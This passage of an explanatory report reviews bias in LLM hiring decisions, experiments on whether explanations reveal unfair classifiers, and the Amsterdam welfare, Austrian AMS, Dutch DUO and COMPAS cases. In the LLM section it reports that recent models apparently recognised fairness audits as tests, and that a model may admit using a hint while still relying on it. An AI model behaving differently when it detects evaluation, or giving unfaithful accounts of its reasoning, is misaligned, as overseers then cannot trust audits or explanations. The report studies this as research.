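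Hase and Potts did not test race or sex. A model trained this way may also admit to using a hint and still use it. The improvement did not extend to hints against an answer, which could matter for discrimination because a name that counts against an applicant resembles such a hint.

Luo and colleagues change the decision instead of the explanation. Their program removes every fact not cited in the model's explanation, then asks the model again. In the nursing example, the second prompt would not reveal anyone's sex. In tests with planted hints, the correlation between a fact's influence and how often it was cited in the explanation rose from about 0.3 to about 0.9. But the program keeps any proxy that is cited. If a candidate's work for an alumni group is cited as a strength, the prompt still reveals the university.

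### What many pairs reveal

An applicant who reads one explanation can't see how the model would have described the same résumé under another name. Comparing the model's explanations for the same résumé under two names shows this, but a single comparison can give a wrong impression of how the model behaves in general.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of identical profiles, one with a typically white name and one with a typically Black name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, made the same decision about both candidates in 22,628 pairs. It accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, so its gap in favour of white names was

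(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.1 percent.

If race had made no difference, the 1,396 split decisions should have divided evenly, give or take a few dozen. Someone who saw a single pair, one of the 443, would have concluded that the model favoured Black candidates.

Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four, including GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear gap. Other groups may fare worse. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Models trained to follow human norms and preferences selected women 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8 percent more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6 percent less often than others. That training greatly increased all three effects.

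The most recent models may be fairer. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference. When a model had to rank candidates, the advantage of being listed first was about as large as any difference between groups.

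Models may show little bias partly because they recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran listed one profile under four names, the models ranked all four equally, and when asked about the request later, their answers usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. They therefore also hid the comparison among candidates of differing quality, and still found no reliable gap. But they used minimal prompts and mostly switched reasoning off. Karvonen and Marks had also found almost no bias with simple prompts, so the newer models might behave differently with a real employer's instructions.

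The direction of bias also depends on which signs of identity the résumés contain. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. The résumés listed languages, hobbies and volunteering. The models could infer ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages, and tended to favour résumés that suggested the candidate was a Chinese or Caucasian man. Asking the models for a short rationale before they decided did not reliably reduce the bias and sometimes increased it.

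Paired tests can also compare explanations. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of two equally qualified candidates who are both rejected. One learns which experience to gain before applying again, and the other gets a single dismissive sentence, a difference that counting rejections would not reveal.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) compared several outputs from five mostly older models for the same 2,484 résumés. The models described women with more words for warmth and fewer for agency, but largely because the researchers had put such words into the résumés. The models also estimated salaries 1 to 3 percent higher for the male versions, and some of that gap remained for several models when only the name, title and pronouns differed. An employer that checked only whom its model chose to interview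 would not have noticed the gap in salary estimates.

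## Experiments on whether explanations help people notice unfairness

The researchers who tested classifiers and language models for bias knew what to look for, but loan officers, recruiters and applicants usually don't. To find out what such people learn from explanations, other researchers have shown them advice from classifiers with a known bias and recorded what they noticed, felt and did.

These experiments measure three outcomes. The first is whether people recognise unfairness, meaning that they can say which feature or group it involves. The second is perceived fairness, which is how fair people feel the classifier is, usually measured on a rating scale. Researchers may also measure whether people's own decisions become fairer when they have the classifier's advice. A loan officer could notice that a classifier marks women down, rate it as unfair, and still refuse loans to the women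 it recommends rejecting.

### Ratings of a classifier that uses race

*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) reports an early experiment in which 160 US workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged predictions of reoffending. The predictions came from a logistic regression trained on the Florida records from the COMPAS dispute, with race among its five features. Half the participants saw predictions from a version trained on the raw data, in which being Black raised a defendant's predicted risk. The other half saw predictions from a version trained on adjusted data, in which race had very little weight.

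Each participant saw one of four styles of explanation:

- Influence: plus and minus signs show how much weight the classifier gives each feature.
- Demographic: percentages show how often past defendants of each age, race and so on had the predicted outcome.
- Sensitivity: counterfactual explanations cover each feature in turn.
- Case-based: a percentage shows how many past defendants with identical features had the predicted outcome.

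Participants rated the fairness of six predictions on a scale from 1 to 7. Two were borderline cases, in which changing only the defendant's race reversed the raw version's prediction. On average, participants rated the adjusted version as fairer and the borderline cases as less fair, so their ratings roughly matched the actual unfairness. Ratings of the borderline cases differed most clearly from the others when participants saw the sensitivity style, probably because it explicitly showed that a defendant of another race would have got a different prediction.

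However, a third of the participants thought that using race to predict crime was fair or were neutral about it. These participants did not rate the raw version as less fair than the adjusted one. A high rating therefore does not prove that someone overlooked the use of race, because they may have noticed it and not minded.

The evidence for the sensitivity style is weaker than it looks. Dodge and colleagues found no sign in their first analysis that it was especially good at exposing the raw version's reliance on race (p = 0.66). The effect appeared only when they accounted for participants' attitudes to race (p = 0.03), and each combination of style and version had only about 20 participants. The experiment also can't show whether explanations change decisions, because participants made their own prediction before they saw the software's.

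### When a proxy replaces the protected feature

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) compared a classifier that openly uses sex, which few lenders would show a loan officer, with one that uses a proxy for it. They took real loans from the lending website Prosper and added an invented sex or university to each applicant's profile. They made women less likely to repay in the data so that the classifier would learn to favour men. In the proxy version, participants saw the applicant's university but not their sex, and some of the universities were women's colleges.

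The 350 US participants judged ten applicants, five men and five women, with the classifier's advice. The classifier predicted that three of the men and two of the women would repay on time, so the ratio of women's to men's selection rates was 0.67. Some participants also saw a bar chart showing how each feature counted for or against the applicant.

All participants then learned that the classifier had failed the four-fifths rule. Some in the proxy version also saw a chart of how strongly each university was associated with women or men, while the rest learned only that proxies exist. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

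The table shows how each step changed the average fairness rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the ratio of selection rates in participants' own decisions. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Step | Rating, sex shown | Rating, university shown | Ratio, sex shown | Ratio, university shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations | −0.89* | +0.11 | −0.13* | −0.10* |
| Disclosing bias, no explanations | −0.29 | −0.21 | +0.09 | +0.04 |
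| Disclosing bias and proxy, no explanations | – | −0.42* | – | +0.06 |
| Disclosing bias, with explanations | −0.01 | −0.43* | +0.09 | +0.10* |
| Disclosing bias and proxy, with explanations | – | −0.66* | – | +0.16* |

Explanations alone helped people recognise the bias when the chart included sex. Their ratings fell by almost one point, and the share who gave unfairness to men or women as a reason for disagreeing with the classifier rose by about 33 percentage points. When the chart included the university instead, neither measure changed significantly.

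In both versions, explanations made people's decisions less fair. Participants who saw explanations approved 13 percentage points fewer women when the profile showed sex, and 7 points fewer when it showed the university, while approvals of men did not change significantly. So the participants who could see that the classifier penalised women also followed it more closely in refusing them, though their decisions were still fairer on average than the classifier's. Goyal and colleagues cite a similar result from Wang, Liang and Yin's experiment on rental housing, in which explanations made participants' decisions less fair even after they stopped receiving the AI's advice.

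A likely reason is that explanations gave people a justification for the classifier's advice. Participants judged universities by their own ideas of prestige when they had no chart, but when they had one, some wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Even after learning about the bias, one participant reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

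Explanations also raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points. But the researchers measured accuracy against data they had biased so that women repaid less often. Someone who followed that bias could therefore score as more accurate.

People who learned which universities were linked to women rated the classifier as less fair, whether or not they saw the bar charts. Their decisions became significantly fairer only if they also saw the charts, perhaps because the charts showed how much the university had counted against each applicant.

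That improvement mostly undid the harm the explanations had caused. Goyal and colleagues also compared people who received both explanations and disclosures with people who received neither. Those who received both recognised the bias better, but the ratio of selection rates in their decisions was not significantly different. On this evidence, a lender that wants fairer decisions would have no reason to introduce both.

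Some of the change between the two rounds may also have come from practice, or from the questions about fairness that everyone answered in between. But the ratio did not change significantly for people who were given no explanations.

### Suspicion changes the errors people make

People may also distrust a classifier without knowing which of its recommendations are wrong. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) recruited 600 people online to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. All participants received the same recommendations, but a third received no explanation.

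The rest saw highlights on the words that LIME identified as most influential. For half of these participants, the classifier used only job-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and for the other half it used only words associated with one sex, such as "husband", "wife" and "engineering". The two classifiers made the same recommendations for all 14 biographies, so any difference in how the two groups responded came from the highlighting.

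Six of the recommendations were wrong, and every error fitted a gender stereotype. The classifiers labeled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors. People who saw the gendered words highlighted rated the classifier as less fair and overrode it more often. According to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary of the study, they were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation than people who saw job-related words highlighted.

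Despite these extra overrides, neither kind of explanation made people more accurate than no explanation did, or better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones. But the gendered highlighting narrowed the gaps in error rates between men and women, while the job-related highlighting widened them.

Decisions can look fairer without being more accurate. For example, someone who follows all the recommendations gets 8 of the 14 right, but misclassifies three of the four women professors and none of the three men professors, a gap of 75 percentage points. If they instead override the classifier and label two of the women "professor", one correctly and one wrongly, they still get 8 right. But they now misclassify only two of the four women professors, so the gap falls to 50 points. The gap among teachers also falls, from 75 points to 42, because they misclassify one of the three women teachers.

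Redistributing errors this way may still be worthwhile if they had all fallen on one group. But it depends on the explanation making people suspicious of the right recommendations. Participants who saw "faculty" highlighted had less reason to be suspicious, even though the recommendations were just as stereotyped. The original bank's loan officers might be similarly reassured if its classifier's decisions were explained by income and late payments while its errors mostly harmed one group.

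Schoeffer and colleagues also cite research in which people became more willing to accept the use of a protected feature after learning that it would equalise error rates between groups. Perceived fairness therefore depends partly on what people know about the results, and a list of influential words does not include that information.

### Accurate information that reassures

Explanations can make people trust an unfair classifier even if every statement in them is true. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested this with a model that predicts who will pass the bar exam, the test US lawyers take to qualify. The model predicts that every Black man will fail and that everyone else will pass.

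The model was right about 93.7 percent of the candidates in the data. Predicting a pass for everyone would have been more accurate, because 94.8 percent of them passed.

In the experiment, 83 online participants each judged eight candidates with the model's advice. Everyone saw the candidate's profile, the prediction, and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. One group saw nothing more, and a second also saw accuracy figures. A third saw those figures, charts comparing the candidate with others on every feature, and three similar candidates.

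All of this was accurate, but none of it showed that the model used only race and sex. The charts included grades and other features that the model ignored. For the similar candidates, participants saw the real exam results. The model's predictions would have revealed more, because it would have predicted that every Black man among them would fail.

People who saw everything agreed with the model on 82.6 percent of candidates, compared with 69.5 percent in the other two groups. They were more likely to repeat the model's mistakes, and they trusted it significantly more than people who saw the least.

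Nobody in any group fully identified the rule, and only three people came close, for example by naming race and family income. Of the 28 participants given the least information, 12 mentioned some problem with race or sex in their comments, and fewer did in the other groups. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement that the model was fair across races was 3.9 among those given the least information and 4.8 in each of the other groups. The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of the model's fairness between the sexes, its overall bias or its ethics.

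Agreement with the model is only an indirect measure of unfair decisions, because someone who agrees that a white candidate will pass is not discriminating against anyone. Correll and colleagues also designed the explanations to persuade, and deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have revealed the rule. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about faithful explanations, but it shows that a company could make a discriminatory model look respectable without stating anything false.

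### Warnings that a classifier treats groups differently

An explanation can also describe the AI's bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 people in the United States decide whether to grant parole. Each person made decisions unaided, with AI recommendations, and with both recommendations and a chart of how biased the AI was and against which ethnic group. The order of the three conditions varied from person to person.

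The study used no real AI. The researchers assigned equal numbers of "grant" and "deny" recommendations to people of each sex and ethnicity, whether or not the person had gone on to reoffend, so half the recommendations were wrong. They generated the bias charts from random numbers and made half of the charts show high bias.

Daish and colleagues measured the gap in each participant's accuracy between Black and white candidates, and between men and women, regardless of which group it favoured. They report that decisions made with the charts were significantly fairer than unaided ones, but only marginally fairer than those made with balanced recommendations and no charts.

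That measure has a serious problem, because participants made 8 decisions unaided, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts. The unaided decisions covered only four candidates from each ethnic group, so a single extra mistake changes the gap by 25 percentage points. Participants were right about 60 percent of the time in all three conditions. The last column of the table shows the average gap, in percentage points, to expect from an unbiased person with that accuracy.

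| Condition | Decisions | Ethnic gap | Sex gap | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 8 | 26.6 | 24.5 | 27 |
| Recommendations | 16 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 19 |
| Recommendations and charts | 32 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 14 |

The gaps Daish and colleagues found are no larger than chance would produce, and they shrink at about the rate expected by chance. They say they found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions in a simulation before the study, but that is hard to reconcile with this calculation. There may be a real benefit, but the experiment's main comparison can't show it.

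The experiment gives better evidence about whether people recognize bias. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias shown in the chart 65 percent of the time, and the group it harmed 60 percent of the time. Many therefore could not read a chart made to show bias, even after a short video on how to use it. Participants also found the system harder to use with the charts than without them.

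### Warnings given to professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment on warnings. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan.

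The applicants were real people who had earlier taken a timed arithmetic test or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had scored well on the test or repaid more of the loan.

About a third of the professionals had no AI advice. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that did not use sex or nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both, and it strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans.

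Everyone with an AI saw how it graded each of the applicant's features, based on LIME. For people with the generic AI, this explanation showed the protected features, and the researchers also warned them that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow the biased and the unbiased AI, and a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues gives the rate as 55 percent for both. People choosing at random between two applicants would agree with the advice about half the time, so this rate alone does not show how strongly the advice influenced the professionals. But in the main analysis, having a human decide did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI.

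The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Before choosing, the German and Italian professionals had tended to say they preferred applicants of their own nationality. Leaving nationality out of the advice did not stop people from acting on these preferences.

Follow-up interviews suggest that the warning had little effect because participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness when the two conflicted. Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The payment scheme created a similar conflict, since anyone who believed men would perform better had a financial reason to choose them. The European Commission's policy design team concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it (EU Policy Lab, 2025).

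This experiment can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the warning, because everyone with the generic AI received both. But it shows that giving professionals both is not a reliable safeguard.

### Finding the disadvantaged group without understanding the measures

People recognise bias better when software calculates the differences between groups for them. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (September 2026), Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues tested a dashboard called FairAware on 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. The dashboard analysed an artificial dataset of 10,000 candidates and an algorithm that suggests vacancies to them. It showed four fairness measures for each group, including the ratio of selection rates, and combined them into an overall score.

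Participants chose a feature, such as age or sex, and had to name the group that fared worst. Of the 70, 42 named the right group, 14 gave unclear answers such as "gender", and 14 were wrong. Some of the right answers may have been guesses, especially for features with only a few groups.

People could name the right group without understanding the measures. The typical score on a test of how the dashboard worked was 40 percent before the tasks and 43 percent afterwards, and these scores did not predict who found the group. People who spent longer on the task did better. People already familiar with fairness measures felt they understood the dashboard better but did not score significantly higher on the test.

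That is enough to signal a problem but not to decide what to do about it. When Verheyden and colleagues asked participants to look for possible causes of the bias, only ten used the page designed to show connections between features. The study did not measure whether anyone's hiring decisions improved.

### Why the results differ

Differences in how well people noticed unfairness came mostly from what the explanations contained. A chart of influential features helps readers notice unfairness if the feature is sex or race and they object to using it. It helps much less when the feature is a university, unless someone also explains which group the university is a proxy for. The information about the bar exam model did not compare results between groups. FairAware compared them directly, and most of its users found the worst-off group.

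Explanations can change how fair people think recommendations are even when the recommendations stay the same, so perceived fairness is limited evidence of whether they are fair. Perceived fairness fell when people saw gendered words and rose when they saw irrelevant statistics.

Noticing that a classifier is biased is not enough to make decisions fairer. A loan officer still has to decide which refusals to reverse, and neither a general warning nor a chart of features identifies them. Goyal and colleagues found the clearest improvement when people had both a chart for each applicant and information about which universities were linked to women, but decisions were still only about as fair as they had been without any explanation.

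For the hypothetical bank with three rules, a more useful explanation might be that, among people who passed the other two rules, the postcode rule refused 18 in group B and none in group A. This would identify the group, the rule and the decisions to review. None of these experiments used real decisions and equal numbers of cases to compare an explanation like that with no explanation.

### How far to trust small online samples

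The bar exam experiment compared two groups of 28 people. Groups that small give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for this kind of research, and smaller differences are harder to detect. The lack of a significant effect on some fairness ratings is therefore weak evidence that there was no effect. In one group, 12 of the 28 people (43 percent) mentioned race or sex, but the true share among similar people could plausibly be from about 25 to 61 percent.

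The Commission's experiment had more than 450 people in each group, enough to detect a difference about a quarter of that size. Its disappointing result is therefore less likely to be due to chance. The experiment on professors and teachers had about 200 people per group, so its evidence on whether explanations make people more accurate is also reasonably reliable.

The experimental tasks differed from real hiring and lending in ways that larger samples wouldn't fix. Most of the experiments used members of the public, each of whom judged fewer than 60 cases, and no applicant would gain or lose a job or loan because of their decisions. They might take more care if this were their job, or less after their thousandth application. Participants also couldn't consult colleagues, request an applicant's file or see how their earlier decisions had worked out.

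The most consistent finding across the experiments is that explanations of individual decisions do not reliably make people's own decisions fairer. Experiments on loans, biographies and hiring support this, and their participants included both professionals and members of the public. The evidence that one style of explanation works better than another is much weaker, because it usually comes from a single experiment with a few dozen people per group.

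## What happened when interpretable classifiers were put to use

Nobody in those experiments stood to lose a benefit or a loan, but public agencies have tried interpretable classifiers on people who did. In a few cases, journalists, auditors or courts later examined the results. Amsterdam built an additive model to screen welfare applications, Austria's employment service published a regression that rated job seekers, and the Dutch student finance agency used a few simple criteria to choose students for fraud checks. COMPAS, a risk score that many US courts use, is a useful contrast because its formula is secret.

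### Amsterdam's welfare model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began work on Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more of the applications with serious errors.

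Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, so anyone with access to it could plot how each feature affected the score. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcode.

In autumn 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates. After hearing their objections, the city reduced the number of features and removed age. The council still wanted the whole project stopped, partly because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead without its support.

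In 2022 the city ran the model on about a year's worth of recent applications. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, and the city counted the mistakes in each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the work of an investigative newsroom that obtained the code and the city's totals, gives these figures for the original model:

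| Measure | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Foreigners fared worse under the model on three of these measures, and Dutch citizens fared worse on the last. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. On that measure, the model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

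Nationality was not among the 15 features, so reading the model's curves could not have revealed the size of these gaps. The city also tested its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

### A correction that did not last

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data, much as in Alcarva's tests on loan applications. It gave less weight to past applicants with a non-Western nationality whose cases had merited investigation, and more weight to those whose cases had not. It did the reverse for applicants with a Western nationality. The model then wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group.

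The correction covered only nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the original model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that reweighting widened this gap. The city had not checked for it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that fixing the average for migrants could leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain districts, no better off.

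In mid-2023 the city piloted the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreign ones. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at picking the applications that deserved one.

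The excess of investigations probably arose because the threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the cases in the training data had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of beneficiaries. The city could have raised the threshold. Lighthouse Reports did not find a clear cause for the reversed bias, even with the code and the results of both versions. A person can read an additive model's curves and still not know why its errors fall on one group, because that also depends on who applies.

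Some of the reversal may have been due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applications came from women and the model wrongly flagged 15 percent overall. A 22 percent difference would then mean that it wrongly flagged about 16.5 percent of women and 13.5 percent of men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in ten.

The city had promised a fair system, but Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, admitted that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He wanted another year of tests. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project instead. He later told the city council that a pilot with such bias would have been hard to justify.

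Amsterdam then went back to caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center. The city also has not corrected its public description of the model. *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch algorithm register, was last changed in September 2025 and lists Smart Check as "out of use", but still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost every sensitive characteristic. That claim reflects the city's hopes before the pilot, and the entry includes none of the pilot's results.

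### Austria's published weight for women

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, wanted to decide how much help to give each job seeker by predicting who would find work. The research firm Synthesis Forschung built the model for it, and Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, published one of its formulas. It is a logistic regression with a constant and 22 weights, which begins

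score = 0.10 − 0.14 × woman − 0.13 × aged 30 to 49 − 0.70 × aged 50 or over …

Each term counts only if it applies to the person. The formula subtracts 0.67 for a health impairment and, for women only, 0.15 for duties of care, such as looking after children. The AMS explained that, in its data, care duties had affected women's chances of finding work but not men's.

The logistic function turns the score into the probability of working at least 90 days in the next seven months. The formula's baseline is an Austrian man under 30 with little schooling, a steady job history in services and no care duties, in a district with a good labour market. His chance is 52 percent. A woman with the same record gets 49 percent, or 45 percent if she has care duties.

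The AMS used the predictions to sort people into three groups. People with a short-term chance of work above 66 percent went into the high group, and those with less than a 25 percent chance of 180 days' work over two years went into the low group. Everyone else went into the middle group.

Anyone with a calculator can use the formula to show that sex alone could change a person's group. Take an Austrian man under 30 with an apprenticeship, a steady history of service jobs and one earlier short spell of unemployment, who lives in the second of five types of district. His score is

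0.10 + 0.28 + 0.65 − 0.34 = 0.69,

which gives a chance of 66.6 percent and puts him in the high group. An otherwise identical woman scores 0.55 and has a chance of 63.4 percent, so she goes into the middle group. In Darwiche and Hirth's terms this proves the classifier biased, and nobody needs a single applicant's file to prove it.

The woman would have received more help than the man, because the AMS planned to give the most support to people in the middle group, like her, and the least to those in the high group, like him. Her lower predicted chance of finding work therefore does not prove that she would have been worse off. Removing sex from the formula would have raised her predicted chance, and she might have lost that help as a result.

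### Discrimination or a description of the labour market

Austria's equal treatment ombud sent the AMS twenty questions about the model in March 2019. In its reply, *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), the AMS argued that the negative weights only reflect the labour market, where women and older people find work less often. It added, correctly, that the choice of starting point is arbitrary. A formula that started from women and added 0.14 for men would make the same predictions. The model's use of sex is therefore relevant evidence, but the minus sign that drew attention is not evidence by itself.

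The AMS also pointed out that the published formula was one of 96. Each had its own weights, and there was one for every combination of two definitions of success, four populations (people with complete records, young people, migrants and people with interrupted careers) and twelve points during a spell of unemployment. For people who had been out of work for a long time, being a woman added points. As a result, women were overrepresented in the middle group and underrepresented in the low group and especially in the high one. Someone who read only the published formula could easily have expected women to be overrepresented in the low group.

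Each formula is simple, but working out how the whole system treats women requires all 96 formulas and the number of women in each group. Job seekers would have learned much less. Under the service's script for advisers, published by the campaign group epicenter.works, advisers name the personal features used, including sex, age and citizenship, when asked. That answer is honest, but a job seeker could not work out from it how much each feature changed her score.

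Whether an accurate prediction leads to discrimination depends on how the agency uses it. If employers unfairly reject women, an agency could use a model that correctly predicts this to give women more help, or it could give them less because their chances of being hired are lower. The AMS planned some of both. People in the low group could choose external support at least twice as intensive as ordinary counselling. But they could get some expensive measures, such as intensive training for skilled jobs, only if an adviser thought they would succeed.

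AMS conceded that people with low predicted chances of finding work might be excluded from certain offers, and that this could involve indirect unequal treatment. It argued that special programmes and reserved budgets for disadvantaged groups kept the risk small and justified what remained. The word "indirect" is open to dispute, since the model uses sex and women's care duties as inputs. If AMS withheld training from people with low predicted chances, fewer of them would find work, and later data would seem to confirm the prediction. *Information That Matters* (2024) lists such self-fulfilling prophecies among the risks raised in earlier reports on the model, along with staff relying too much on its output and getting too little training in overruling it.

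When the service compared trial predictions with advisers' judgement, the two agreed in three cases out of four, and where they differed the advisers tended to be slightly more pessimistic. The service therefore planned an extra check before any adviser could move someone down into the low group. It claimed an accuracy of at least 80 percent for the high group and 85 percent for the low one, but it gave no separate figures for women and men, which would have shown whether the model was as accurate for women as for men.

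### How the Austrian model ended

The AMS never fully tested these plans. According to *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), it piloted the model briefly in autumn 2018 and never ran it live. Advisers throughout the country were to start using it in January 2021, but the data protection authority prohibited it in August 2020. The authority objected that no law specifically permitted this kind of profiling and that advisers might simply adopt the computed result.

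A federal administrative court sided with the AMS in December 2020. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), annulled that judgment and sent the case back. On 1 September 2025 the lower court again ruled for the AMS, because advisers kept the final decision and could use further information to override the model. The data protection authority could still try an extraordinary appeal, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025).

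The AMS's victory has no practical effect, because the prohibition had forced it to delete the data and nearly everything it had developed, worth about €2.5 million. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said the AMS would not revive the project (VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*). All these rulings concerned data protection, and none decided whether the weight for women was unlawful discrimination, the question that publishing the formula had raised.

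### The Dutch student grant checks

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a higher grant than those who live at home. From 2012 the student finance agency, DUO, used a risk profile to choose whose address to check. The profile used three criteria, and students scored higher if they were in vocational education instead of at a university, were younger, or lived close to their parents. Staff then picked students from the resulting list, and inspectors visited their homes. Students who could not show they lived there had to repay part of the grant and usually pay a fine.

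The classifier is very easy to read. Origin is not one of its criteria, and each criterion has a plausible rationale. For example, a student who rents a room two streets from her parents has little obvious reason to move out. But students from migrant families in the Netherlands are more often in vocational education and more often live near their parents, so the profile flagged them disproportionately.

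Suppose two groups each have 100 students, five of whom cheat. If 20 students in group A and 60 in group B fit the profile, and cheating is no more common among them than among the rest, inspectors will visit 19 honest students in A and 57 in B. They will also catch one cheat in A and three in B. Cheating will then appear three times as common in group B in the agency's records, although the true rates are equal.

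DUO did not record students' migration background, so it could not tell from its own files whether students from migrant families were selected more often. In June 2023 journalists from the broadcaster NOS and the investigative platform Investico asked lawyers for accused students about their clients, and reported that nearly all came from migrant families. The sample was biased, since only some students go to a lawyer, but the government suspended the profile in response and ordered an investigation. Statistics Netherlands later supplied totals by migration background, and the non-profit auditor Algorithm Audit compared them with DUO's selections. Students with a non-European background were overrepresented among those with high risk scores and among those staff selected for checks.

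Once the comparison existed, the rules were simple enough for an auditor to ask which of the three criteria caused the gap and what evidence DUO had for each. DUO could not adequately justify them. The education minister apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024. In November 2024 the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students because DUO had obtained the evidence against them unlawfully. The government did not require proof that a particular student had been honest, which DUO could hardly have established years later.

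### COMPAS and the cost of secrecy

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending, and its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), has never published the full formula. In 2016 ProPublica compiled the Florida rearrest data that researchers have reused since. Among black defendants who faced no new charge within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0 percent of black defendants and 47.7 percent of white defendants as low risk.

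Northpointe replied that these were the wrong rates to compare. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely it is to be right, and by that standard the groups were similar. Among defendants with medium or high scores in ProPublica's own data, 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended.

Both sets of figures are correct. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, t the share of reoffenders whom the score flags, and v the share of flagged people who reoffend. The score flags pt people correctly for each person in the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − v)/v wrong ones, and wrong flags can fall only on the 1 − p who do not reoffend. The false positive rate is therefore

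p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × t.

In these data, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. Suppose a score flagged 60 percent of the reoffenders in each group, and 60 percent of the people it flagged in each group reoffended. It would still wrongly flag about 42 percent of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 26 percent of the white ones. Amsterdam faced the same conflict. When it equalised one kind of error between nationalities, the gap in the reliability of its flags grew.

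This part of the dispute is about which errors matter most, so publishing the formula would not have resolved it. The short CORELS rule list has a similar racial gap in its errors, even though anyone can read it.

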